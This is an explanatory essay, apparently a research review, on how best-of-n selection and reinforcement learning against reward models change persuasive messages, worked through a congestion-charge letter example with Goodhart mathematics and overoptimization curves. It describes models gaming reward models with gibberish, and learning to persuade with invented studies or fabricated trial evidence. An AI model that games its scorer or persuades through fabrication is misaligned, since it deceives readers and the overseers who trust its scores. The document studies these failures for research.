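# How the character of persuasive messages changes with optimization strength

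## Weak and strong optimization of persuasive messages

A language model can write any number of persuasive messages. Anyone who can score those messages can optimize them, either by keeping the ones that score well or by training the model until it writes mostly high-scoring messages. Researchers have tried both. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, picked the best of a dozen or more candidate replies while models argued politics with British adults. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict.

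Experiments like these raise the question of whether stronger optimization produces different kinds of messages. Optimization strength is how far a procedure pushes messages towards a high score. Researchers measure it by the number of drafts, the number of training steps, the gain in score, or the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far a model's output has moved from where it started.

Suppose a city plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. A campaign group asks a language model for drafts of a letter that will persuade residents to support the charge. The group wants a draft to produce belief shift, which is a resident's agreement with the charge after reading, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus the same resident's agreement before. If agreement goes from 40 to 46, the shift is 6 points.

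### Scoring the drafts

Asking residents about every draft would be slow and expensive, so the group trains a reward model, which predicts a judgement or an effect from a text. It sends out a few thousand different letters, records each reader's agreement before and after reading, and adjusts a second language model until the single number it outputs tracks the recorded changes in agreement. The reward model can then score a new letter in a moment without a reader. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for conversations, using 56,283 of them to turn a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o into a predictor of belief change.

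Ordinary chatbot training also uses reward models, but they usually predict approval rather than persuasion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that people compare answers to the same question, and the reward model learns which ones they prefer. A letter that residents rate highly may not change their minds.

The proxy reward is the score that the procedure increases. It stands for the gold reward, which for the campaign is how much the messages shift actual residents.

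### Choosing the best of n drafts

In best-of-n, the group asks the model for n drafts, runs each through the reward model and posts the one with the highest score. If four drafts score 3.1, 5.4, 4.0 and 2.2, the 5.4 goes out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the rule as

y* = arg max r(x, y_k), for k = 1, …, n

where x is the prompt, y_1 to y_n are the drafts and r is the reward model. The language model itself stays exactly as it was. Ask it again tomorrow and it will write the same mixture of good and bad letters.

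Best-of-n is limited because it only chooses among letters that the model would have written anyway. With n drafts, no letter can become more than n times as likely as before. If a trick turns up in one draft in a thousand, the chance that it appears in any of twelve drafts is about 1.2 percent, so it reaches residents at most that often, however high the reward model scores it. Choosing from a dozen drafts therefore mostly changes how often already common features appear.

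### Training with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes a batch of letters, often several to the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores each letter.
3. The training algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Letters that scored above the average become slightly more probable, and letters that scored below it slightly less.
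4. The adjusted model writes the next batch.

Wei and colleagues ran 100 training steps, and the effects of the steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each step multiplies the odds of the one-in-a-thousand trick by 1.1. After 100 steps the odds have grown almost 14,000-fold, and the trick appears in about 93 percent of letters. The model has also started to write variations on the trick, and training has strengthened the ones that score best. So a trained model can routinely write letters that the original would practically never have produced. RL tends to extract whatever reward is available, and Lambert calls it "a very strong optimizer" for this sort of reason.

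The same compounding would also make a rare but excellent argument more common. RL reinforces whatever scores well and has no built-in bias toward tricks, so whether tricks win is an empirical question.

Trainers usually penalize the model for moving away from its initial version. In the version of this method that Eisenstein and colleagues describe, the model maximizes its expected reward minus a constant times its KL divergence from the initial model.

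### What KL divergence measures

Take a letter written by the optimized model. Divide its probability under the optimized model by its probability under the original, take the natural logarithm, and average over many such letters. In symbols,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the optimized distribution of letters and Q the original one. The unit is the nat. The result is zero when both models write the same letters equally often, and it grows as the optimized model comes to write letters that the original seldom wrote. For a small case, say the original model opens half its letters with air quality and half with journey times, and the optimized model opens 90 percent with air quality. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

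*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. This gives about 1.6 nats for twelve drafts, 2.0 for twenty and 5.9 for a thousand. The paper goes up to 60,000 drafts, or roughly 10 nats. Best-of-n is therefore weak only at small sizes, such as those a persuasion experiment has used, and an RL run stopped after a few steps would also be weak.

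Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the strength of best-of-n and RL, because in their experiments RL used far more KL for a comparable effect. The congestion letters show how this can happen. A model in training may drift into opening every letter with "Dear neighbour", which adds KL without raising the score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter the letters' effect a great deal and add little KL. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by proxy score. A comparison between best-of-12 and 100 steps of RL is therefore better based on score gained, where both studies report a comparable score.

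### Two claims about what gets selected

The hypothesis about optimization strength contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The weak-selection claim is that when a procedure picks from a few drafts, the winner wins mostly because of argument quality, which is how far the message gives true, relevant reasons for its conclusion. The case for it is that a model's everyday drafts differ in argument quality. One letter explains how the charge would speed up the buses, another wanders, and outright tricks are too rare to matter among twelve drafts. The case against is that everyday drafts also differ in length, confidence and how many figures they quote. If a model gets some of its figures wrong, a letter with more figures will usually contain more errors, so if readers respond to figures, choosing among even twelve drafts is enough to select for errors. It would count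 against the claim if winning letters persuaded better than randomly chosen drafts while arguing no better, or while containing a larger share of falsehoods.

The strong-optimization claim is that exploits dominate after hard optimization. An exploit is a feature that raises the score without improving the argument, by misleading either the scorer or the audience. The claim rests mainly on the limited supply of good reasons. Once a letter supporting a congestion charge contains all the good reasons for it, the score can only be raised in other ways, such as by adding invented claims, which are unlimited in supply.

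If a persuader kept getting more persuasive through long training without using more exploits, that would be evidence against this. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, provide what is perhaps partial evidence of this kind. They used RL to train a small Llama model against a simulated audience, a language model that reports beliefs in place of a human listener, and found that training can teach the persuader to include more information and to calibrate better. However, the added information could be true reasons or invented ones, and one would need to check the claims to know which.

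A rising count of exploits would not establish the strong-optimization claim either, because a model could learn to fabricate while its gains came from clearer prose and a better order of points. Exploits "dominate" only if they cause most of the persuasive force that training added. One could test this by removing the fabrications from the letter and checking whether it loses most of that added force.

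The evidence is also limited because no known study has run both weak and strong optimization on the same persuasion reward with human readers. Hackenburg and colleagues studied British adults on current politics, while Wei and colleagues used a simulated juror on historical trials, so differences between their results may not be due to optimization strength alone.

### Two gaps between score and argument

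Three drafts of the letter show where things can come apart. The numbers are illustrative.

| Draft | Predicted shift | Actual shift | Argument quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Every car that enters at eight in the morning slows all the others. A charge makes drivers count that cost, and those who can travel later will." | 5 | 5 | High |
| "A study of 40 cities found that charges cut child asthma admissions by 62 percent within a year." (There is no such study.) | 8 | 8 | Low |
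| "Fair fair evidence-based 47% 47% neighbours, community fair 47%" | 14 | 0 | None |

The scorer gap is the difference between the predicted and actual belief shift. The "fair fair 47%" draft exploits this gap. The reward model was trained only on normal letters, so its output on strange text can be almost anything. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare tokens (word-pieces) because a quirk of the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores. If the campaign posts this letter, residents will throw it away. The campaign will have misjudged the letter and wasted its postage, but it won't have misled any residents.

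The argument gap is the difference between how much a message actually shifts beliefs and how good its argument is. The asthma letter exploits this gap. It shifted residents' beliefs by 8 points, exactly as the reward model predicted, but it did so with a false claim.

More data, a larger reward model or a fresh round of letters to real residents should narrow the scorer gap, but not the argument gap. A perfect predictor of belief shift would always rank the asthma letter above the honest one, and so would a campaign that skipped the reward model and tested each draft on residents directly. Better prediction could even leave readers worse off, since it steers the optimizer away from gibberish and towards text that persuades people.

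Much of the general research on overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, concerns the scorer gap. Gao and colleagues, who plotted overoptimization in detail, used a large reward model in place of human labellers, so their gold reward was the label itself. They say the main limitation of this setup is that it doesn't capture how labels can differ from what people really want. Their example of that difference is a robotic hand that, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The asthma letter is an example of the same problem in a persuasive message.

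In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the juror model reports its own belief, so there is no separate predictor to fool. But if the juror stands in for a person, the scorer gap returns as the difference between what sways the juror and what would sway the person. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated receivers may not respond as people do. A fabrication that wins over the juror might mislead a human reader or strike them as obvious nonsense, and the juror's reported belief does not show which.

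### How researchers measure quality and exploits

Nobody has a meter for argument quality. Studies use stand-ins, and each of them misses something.

Factual accuracy is the most direct measure. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation and had a model with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, counting anything above 50 as accurate. The correlation with professional fact-checkers was 0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for the ratings. But the share of accurate claims can be hard to interpret. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The accurate share was 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under a different instruction. On those averages, each conversation contained at least 15 accurate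 claims and 9 inaccurate ones, instead of fewer than 8 and about 2. Whether that is a better argument depends on how one weighs the additional accurate claims against the additional inaccurate ones. Accuracy also doesn't measure relevance, since a claim like "London introduced a congestion charge in 2003" is true but supports very little.

Grounding measures whether a claim matches the case file, rather than whether it is true. Wei and colleagues used criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. If the prosecutor model mentions a witness, document or number that is not on the list, an auditing model counts a fabrication. If the prosecutor distorts an item that is on the list, for example by describing a sighting of a man of similar build near the shop as a positive identification inside it, the auditor records a misrepresentation. Grounding is far easier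 to check than a claim about the world at large, but it is a narrow test. The fabrication count does not include omissions, such as when a prosecutor quotes four damning items correctly and leaves out a fifth that clears the defendant. It also excludes conclusions drawn from real evidence, however unjustified.

Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers were checking verdicts the auditor had already given, which tends to encourage agreement. The 30 trials also came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty on bad tactics. The check therefore did not cover the models trained for belief shift alone, where the fabrication counts matter most.

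Another approach is to measure whether listeners end up right. An experimenter gives a judge a question with a known answer, lets optimized persuaders argue, and checks whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls. This captures the effects of irrelevant points, omissions and bad inferences together, since anything that leads the judge to a wrong answer lowers accuracy. The method works for questions with a known answer, such as "Did traffic fall in the year after the charge?", but not for ones like "Should the city adopt the charge?"

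The remaining method is to code tactics, which means listing persuasive moves, deciding which are acceptable, and marking which ones appear in each message. Lies and threats are reasonably clear cases. Emotional appeals and social proof (pointing to what most people do or think) are harder, and research groups code them in opposite ways. Wei and colleagues, whose list has 42 strategies, count social proof and appeals to guilt, fear and anger as aligned. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats appeals to fear and guilt, and pressure to conform, as manipulative cues.

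I don't think either group has made a slip.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by process, as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The same sentence can do that to one reader and inform another. "Seven in ten residents already support the charge" is a lie if the poll doesn't exist. If the poll is real, the sentence is both modest evidence in favor of the charge and pressure to conform. "Children on Mill Road breathe these fumes on the way to school" is meant to frighten, but if the fumes are bad and the charge would reduce them, the fear responds to a good reason to support it. A coder who sees only the letter can't tell whether the poll is real or whether the fear is proportionate.

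Written definitions are of limited help in telling acceptable persuasion from unacceptable persuasion. Wei and colleagues define social proof as pointing to the majority on the assumption that the claim is accurate and beneficial, but the definition doesn't help a reader judge whether that assumption holds. Their definitions of "negative emotion appeal", which they consider acceptable, and "threats", which they consider unacceptable, both mention using negative consequences to influence someone.

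Whether the evidence supports the strong-optimization claim can depend on how the messages are coded. Suppose training shifts the congestion letters from citing traffic data to describing frightened children, with every fact still correct. The letters would then be more manipulative by Akbulut and colleagues' cues but show no problem by Wei and colleagues' list.

Counting tactics is also a poor way to judge whether they work. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. So if a model uses twice as many dubious tactics after training and shifts beliefs more, the extra shift may come from the tactics or from something else that training changed.

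## What probability theory predicts when selection gets harder

Both claims about selection depend on how much of a high score comes from quality and how much from error. We can calculate this split for simple models of scoring using probability theory. The models apply to both gaps, with "quality" meaning the actual belief shift for the scorer gap and argument quality for the argument gap.

The simplest model adds quality and noise:

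S = X + Z

S is a letter's score, X is its quality, and Z is an error independent of quality, so a good letter is as likely as a bad one to get a lucky score. If X and Z both follow normal distributions (bell curves), then, as Gao and colleagues show, letters with score s have an average quality of

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction at the end is the share of an unusually high score that comes from quality. Suppose the quality of the congestion letters has a standard deviation of 2 points and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The variances are 4 and 1, so the share is 4/5. If a letter scores 5 points above average, then on average 4 of those points come from quality and 1 comes from error. If the error had a standard deviation of 4 points, the share would be 4/20, and only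 1 of the 5 points would come from quality.

Quality makes up the same fraction of the winning letter's lead over the average, however many letters the campaign chooses from. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 letters scores about 2.3 points above average, and half of that is quality. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 points above average, and half of that is still quality. As the campaign selects harder, quality and error keep rising in the same proportion. So in this model, if weak selection mostly rewards quality, strong selection does too.

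Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The loss to noise is its mildest version, called regressional Goodhart. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A campaign in this position gets a worse letter than the score indicates, but still a better one than a random choice would give.

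A normal model of this kind fits some real data well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat optimization as a choice among independent normal draws, guided by M pairwise comparisons and limited to a KL divergence of K. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the fraction of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Best-of-12, at about 1.6 nats, can gain at most 1.8 standard deviations by this bound, and a perfect judge of 12 letters would gain 1.6. The second term in the bound limits how much selection can help. Once K passes roughly log(pM), harder selection can't raise the ceiling on quality, because the comparisons contain too little information. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000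 comparisons, and the best quality they could reach grew roughly as √log M, with fits (R²) between 0.947 and 0.992. Since a larger reward model supplied the "true" quality, the result bears on the scorer gap only.

### A rare exploit among the drafts

Independent noise describes the asthma letter poorly, because the letter's extra points come from one feature, the invented study. Suppose instead that quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that the scorer measures it perfectly, and that 1 percent of drafts contain an exploit worth 3 extra points. This bonus is large, since an average draft with the exploit scores 3 and only about one honest draft in 740 scores higher.

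The chance that the best-of-n winner contains the exploit is

P(n) = n p ∫ φ(x) F(x + b)^(n−1) dx, with F(s) = (1 − p) Φ(s) + p Φ(s − b)

Here p is the share of drafts with the exploit, b is its bonus, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The integral takes a draft with the exploit, lets its quality x vary, and gives the chance that the other n − 1 drafts all score lower. Numerical integration gives these results:

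| Drafts with the exploit | Bonus | n = 4 | n = 12 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 3 | 3.8% | 10% | 49% | 96% |
| 10% | 3 | 33% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 1 | 38% | 52% | 74% | 86% |

The third row fits the two claims about selection. With four or twelve drafts the winner is usually honest, and with a thousand it almost never is. But best-of-12 looks clean here mainly because the twelve drafts usually don't include the exploit. At least one of them contains it in 11.4 percent of cases, and it wins in 10.2 percent, so it nearly always wins when it is present.

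The other rows show that no particular n counts as mild selection. If one draft in ten contains the exploit, the exploit wins two times in three at n = 12. A tactic that appears in a fifth of drafts and adds a single point nearly doubles its share at n = 4, but a rare exploit with a small bonus still loses 85 percent of the time at n = 1,000.

Which row of this table best fits real persuasive messages depends on the tactic. A wholly invented study may be rare in a model's ordinary output (fabrication rates before training are discussed with the simulated audiences), but inaccurate claims are not. Going by the averages from Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o made about two per conversation even under instructions that did not push it towards facts. The bottom rows are therefore a better guide to ordinary errors than the third row.

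### When higher scores mean worse letters

In the exploit model with p = 1 percent and b = 3, letters that score 2.5 have an average quality of 2.0, while letters that score 3.5 average only 1.1 because most of those contain the exploit. This is extremal Goodhart, where the link between score and quality holds over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The same could happen with statistics if a campaign's reward model were trained on letters with at most four each and then scored a letter with thirty.

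Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main reason that quality eventually fell in their experiments, since normal, independent noise can't make it fall. The exploit model shows how a fall can come about:

| Number of drafts | Winner's average quality, no exploit | Winner's average quality, 1% exploit worth 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.71 |
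| 400 | 2.97 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.63 |

With 400 drafts, about four contain the exploit. The winner is usually the best of those four rather than the best of all 400, so its quality is lower than that of the winner from 50 drafts. As the pool grows beyond 400, more drafts contain the exploit, and selection again rewards quality among them. In this model, very hard selection produces well-argued letters that also cite a nonexistent study.

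These figures assume that the exploit doesn't affect the rest of the letter's quality. If the invented study also lowered argument quality by 2 points, the winner would still average about 1.3 at n = 12, but at n = 1,000 it would average −0.3, which is worse than a letter chosen at random.

The double turn in the table is at odds with the main theorem of Khalaf and colleagues. It concerns best-of-n and some related methods, and it holds that if the true reward is bounded, its average either moves in one direction as selection gets harder or turns exactly once. This would leave four patterns:

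- steady improvement
- improvement followed by decline, which they call reward hacking
- decline followed by improvement, which they call reward grokking
- immediate decline.

In the exploit model, the winner's average quality rises, falls and rises again as n grows. Bounding quality at plus or minus 10 would satisfy the theorem's condition and barely change these values. The proof seems to go wrong by applying a result about sign changes to a function that itself varies with n. A narrower version of the theorem does hold. If average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, the winner's average quality changes direction at most once as n rises.

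Khalaf and colleagues propose measuring true quality on a sample of responses and solving for the n at which it peaks. This works well when there is a single peak. Several exploits of different sizes and frequencies may produce several peaks, and a campaign that finds one of them can't assume that every smaller n is safe and every larger n is worse.

A fixed bonus is also a special case. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let correct and incorrect answers each have their own normal distribution of scores. Whichever group scores higher on average gains when n goes from one to two. As n grows large, the group with the wider spread wins, because the maximum of many draws depends on the spread more than on the average. If correct answers have the higher average and incorrect ones the wider spread, selection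 helps at first and hurts later. The highest scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. Yano and colleagues describe this as a rough crossover point rather than the exact best n.

The crossover, n*, depends heavily on the spread of scores. Suppose sound letters average 1 point more than unsound ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the unsound letters have a standard deviation of 1.5, but about 3,000 if theirs is 1.25. A researcher who knew only the average scores could not tell whether best-of-12 was below the crossover or above it.

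Letters with invented claims could well have the wider spread of scores, since some invented claims are ridiculous and others are more striking than any real finding. But this is a guess. If sound letters have the wider spread, they would win almost every time in a large enough pool, even if they score worse on average.

### Why reinforcement learning reaches further

Best-of-n can only choose among the original model's own drafts. RL starts from the same material in one sense, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. RL makes behaviours common that were too unlikely for anyone to find by sampling, but Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that it should not be described as adding new behaviours to the model's range, since they were already possible.

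Making an exploit rarer adds far more drafts to best-of-n than training steps to RL. If the exploit always wins when it appears, best-of-n needs about 2,700 drafts per letter to get it into 93 percent of chosen letters when one draft in a thousand contains it, and 2.7 million when one in a million does. In the earlier illustration of RL, where each training step multiplies the exploit's odds by 1.1, reaching 93 percent takes 100 steps in the first case and 172 in the second.

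RL also builds on features it has already made common. Suppose a very effective letter combines an invented study with an invented official who vouches for it, and each appears independently in one draft in a thousand. One draft in a million has both, so a pool of a thousand drafts contains such a letter about 0.1 percent of the time. If the study alone raises the score, RL first makes the study common. After that, about one draft in a thousand has both, and RL can reinforce the combination.

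This depends on the first part raising the score by itself. If neither the study nor the official raises the score alone, RL has nothing to reinforce until the model happens to write both. In a training run that samples 100,000 letters, the chance that any letter contains both is about 10 percent. RL can reach very rare exploits, but only if the model happens to sample one or can get there through a series of steps that each raise the score.

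Greater reach doesn't guarantee worse letters, either. Wahi notes that a method can move far from the original model in a direction where the scorer stays accurate, and that a small move can concentrate on an exploit the model already uses. The outcome depends on where the scorer's errors are.

### Heavy tails

The normal distributions used so far have light tails, so extreme scores are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a score above s falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(ts) P(S > s) goes to infinity as s grows, for every t > 0. Wealth and city sizes are roughly heavy-tailed, and a single huge value can dominate their average.

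Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how heavy-tailed error affects RL with a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some other model has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If quality is light-tailed, that model's average quality can be practically the same as the original's.

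For example, suppose the chance of a score above s is 1/s³, so that one letter in a trillion scores above 10,000. If the share of letters scoring above 10,000 rises to one in a thousand and the proportions among the other letters stay the same, the average score goes up by at least 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, far less than for best-of-12. Average quality hardly changes, because the other 999 letters in every thousand are the same mixture as before. With normally distributed scores, the bound from Aouad and colleagues implies that a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

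The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that in practice the score and the KL divergence both grow. They also proved that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker.

Best-of-n is much less exposed to the heavy-tailed problem. It can make a letter at most n times as likely, so raising a letter's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand would take at least a billion drafts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more general result for scores with "sub-Weibull" tails, which include some heavy tails but not ones as heavy as 1/s³. For such scores, the average under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, and best-of-n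 avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

Simple selection can still fail when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping every letter that scores above some threshold. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the chosen letters returns to that of an unselected letter, because nearly every very high score comes from a very large error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use "weak Goodhart" for cases where further optimization is useless for the real goal and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it is harmful, and they show that the tail of the error determines which one occurs.

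Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. For one of the reward models, scores for random token strings were ambiguous but consistent with light tails. They also searched for token strings with very high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, these were models of general preference, and a model of belief shift could have different tails.

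### Which assumptions fail for persuasion

Belief shift has a maximum, so the mathematics of unlimited scores doesn't strictly apply to it. A resident who starts at 40 on a scale of 100 can move up by at most 60 points. If a trick worth 60 points appears in one letter in a thousand, it adds only 0.06 points to the average shift. If tricks cause a large gain in the average, many of the letters must therefore contain them, which makes the problem easier to detect. A reward model's raw output may have no maximum, so if a campaign optimizes that output without capping it, tricks in a few letters could cause a large gain.

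The most doubtful assumption is that quality and error are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt it as well. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should keep rising as selection gets harder. Gao and colleagues had found that it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality depend on each other, although they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

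The paper's counterexample shows that a little dependence between error and quality is enough to make hard selection fail. Quality is standard normal. Letters with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other letters get no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed. Yet a score above 6 comes from a middling letter with a large error about a million times as often as from an excellent letter. The paper gives 0 as the limit of average quality as selection gets harder. The limit is actually 1, because the selected letters concentrate near the top of the middling range, but that is still only about as good as the best of four random letters, chosen by true quality.

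Allowing the goal and the error to be dependent can also change how their tails affect the outcome. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, earlier work that assumed independence found weak Goodhart, which got worse as the error's tail got thicker. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which allows dependence, finds strong Goodhart in this case, and it gets worse as the error's tail gets lighter.

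In persuasion, quality and error could be related in several ways. A letter has limited room, so an invented study may take the place of a real argument, and high error would then go with low quality. But a careful, well-organized letter may also make an invented study more believable, and high error would then go with high quality. The value of a fabrication probably also depends on the case. If the evidence for a congestion charge is strong, honest letters can score well and an invented study adds little. If the evidence is weak, honest letters all score about the same, so even a small bonus from an invented study is enough to decide which letter wins.

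## Measured curves of reward-model overoptimization

In theory, harder selection can keep raising quality, stop raising it, or lower it, depending on the scorer's errors. Gao and colleagues measured the effect with actual reward models by optimizing a language model harder and harder against a proxy and tracking the gold reward. Later work on overoptimization mostly starts from their curves.

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. The experiment went like this:

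1. A GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept back for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all of them were smaller than the gold model.
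4. They optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-n they went up to 60,000 drafts. For RL they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm.

Gold rewards were shifted so that the original model averaged 0, and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With both methods, the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

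Scores on individual questions change less smoothly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten drafts was "A sponge". With 100 drafts it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34 instead of 0.48. With 30,000 drafts it was a description of a pothole that damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The gold reward is itself only another model's score, and the curves measure how far the proxy departs from it.

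Human judgements follow a similar curve. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with varying amounts of optimization against one reward model, and asked human labellers to compare the results with the posts' original summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until higher reward-model scores corresponded to lower human preference.

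### The two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The square root is a natural choice because KL grows with the square of small changes to the model. If scores are normally distributed, raising their average by m standard deviations takes a KL of at least m²/2 nats, so the largest possible gain is proportional to d.

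For best-of-n, the gold reward R fitted

R(d) = d(a − b d)

and for RL it fitted

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods. The term with a gives the gain, and the term with b gives the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is a poor guide to very light RL because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and the researchers say it probably fails there. They tried versions with a finite slope, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra constant.

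Each peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n,

dR/dd = a − 2b d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

and the gold reward at the peak is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL,

dR/dd = a − b log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward at the peak is b exp(a/b − 1).

The best-of-n curve falls faster after its peak than the RL curve does. At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of zero, so all the improvement is lost. The RL formula still gives 61 percent of the peak gain at twice its own peak distance, and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that peak distance.

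### Where a dozen drafts would fall

For n = 12 drafts, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.57 nats, and its square root, d, is 1.25. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward d(a − bd) is 1.25 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.25), or about 0.86. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 nats, or about 147 drafts.

| Drafts | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, as a share of the peak |
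| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 86% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 92% |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 66% |

With these values, a campaign gets most of the available improvement from a dozen drafts. The gold reward is within 5 percent of its peak from about 30 to 1,080 drafts, so the exact choice of n within that range matters little.

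However, the effect of choosing the best of twelve drafts depends on the reward model. The share of the peak gain is 1 − (1 − d/d*)², where d* is the distance at which the gain peaks. With a more reliable reward model, for which b was 0.1, twelve drafts would give only 44 percent of the peak gain. If b were 0.5, the gain would peak at about six drafts, and the best of twelve would already be slightly overoptimized.

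*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL formula is only an upper limit. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time, and the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. But the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing.

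The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same draft twice. If no draft has a probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With twelve letters, the error is below 0.0003 nats if no letter has a probability above one in a million. The error is negligible for persuasive letters, though it could be large for one-word answers.

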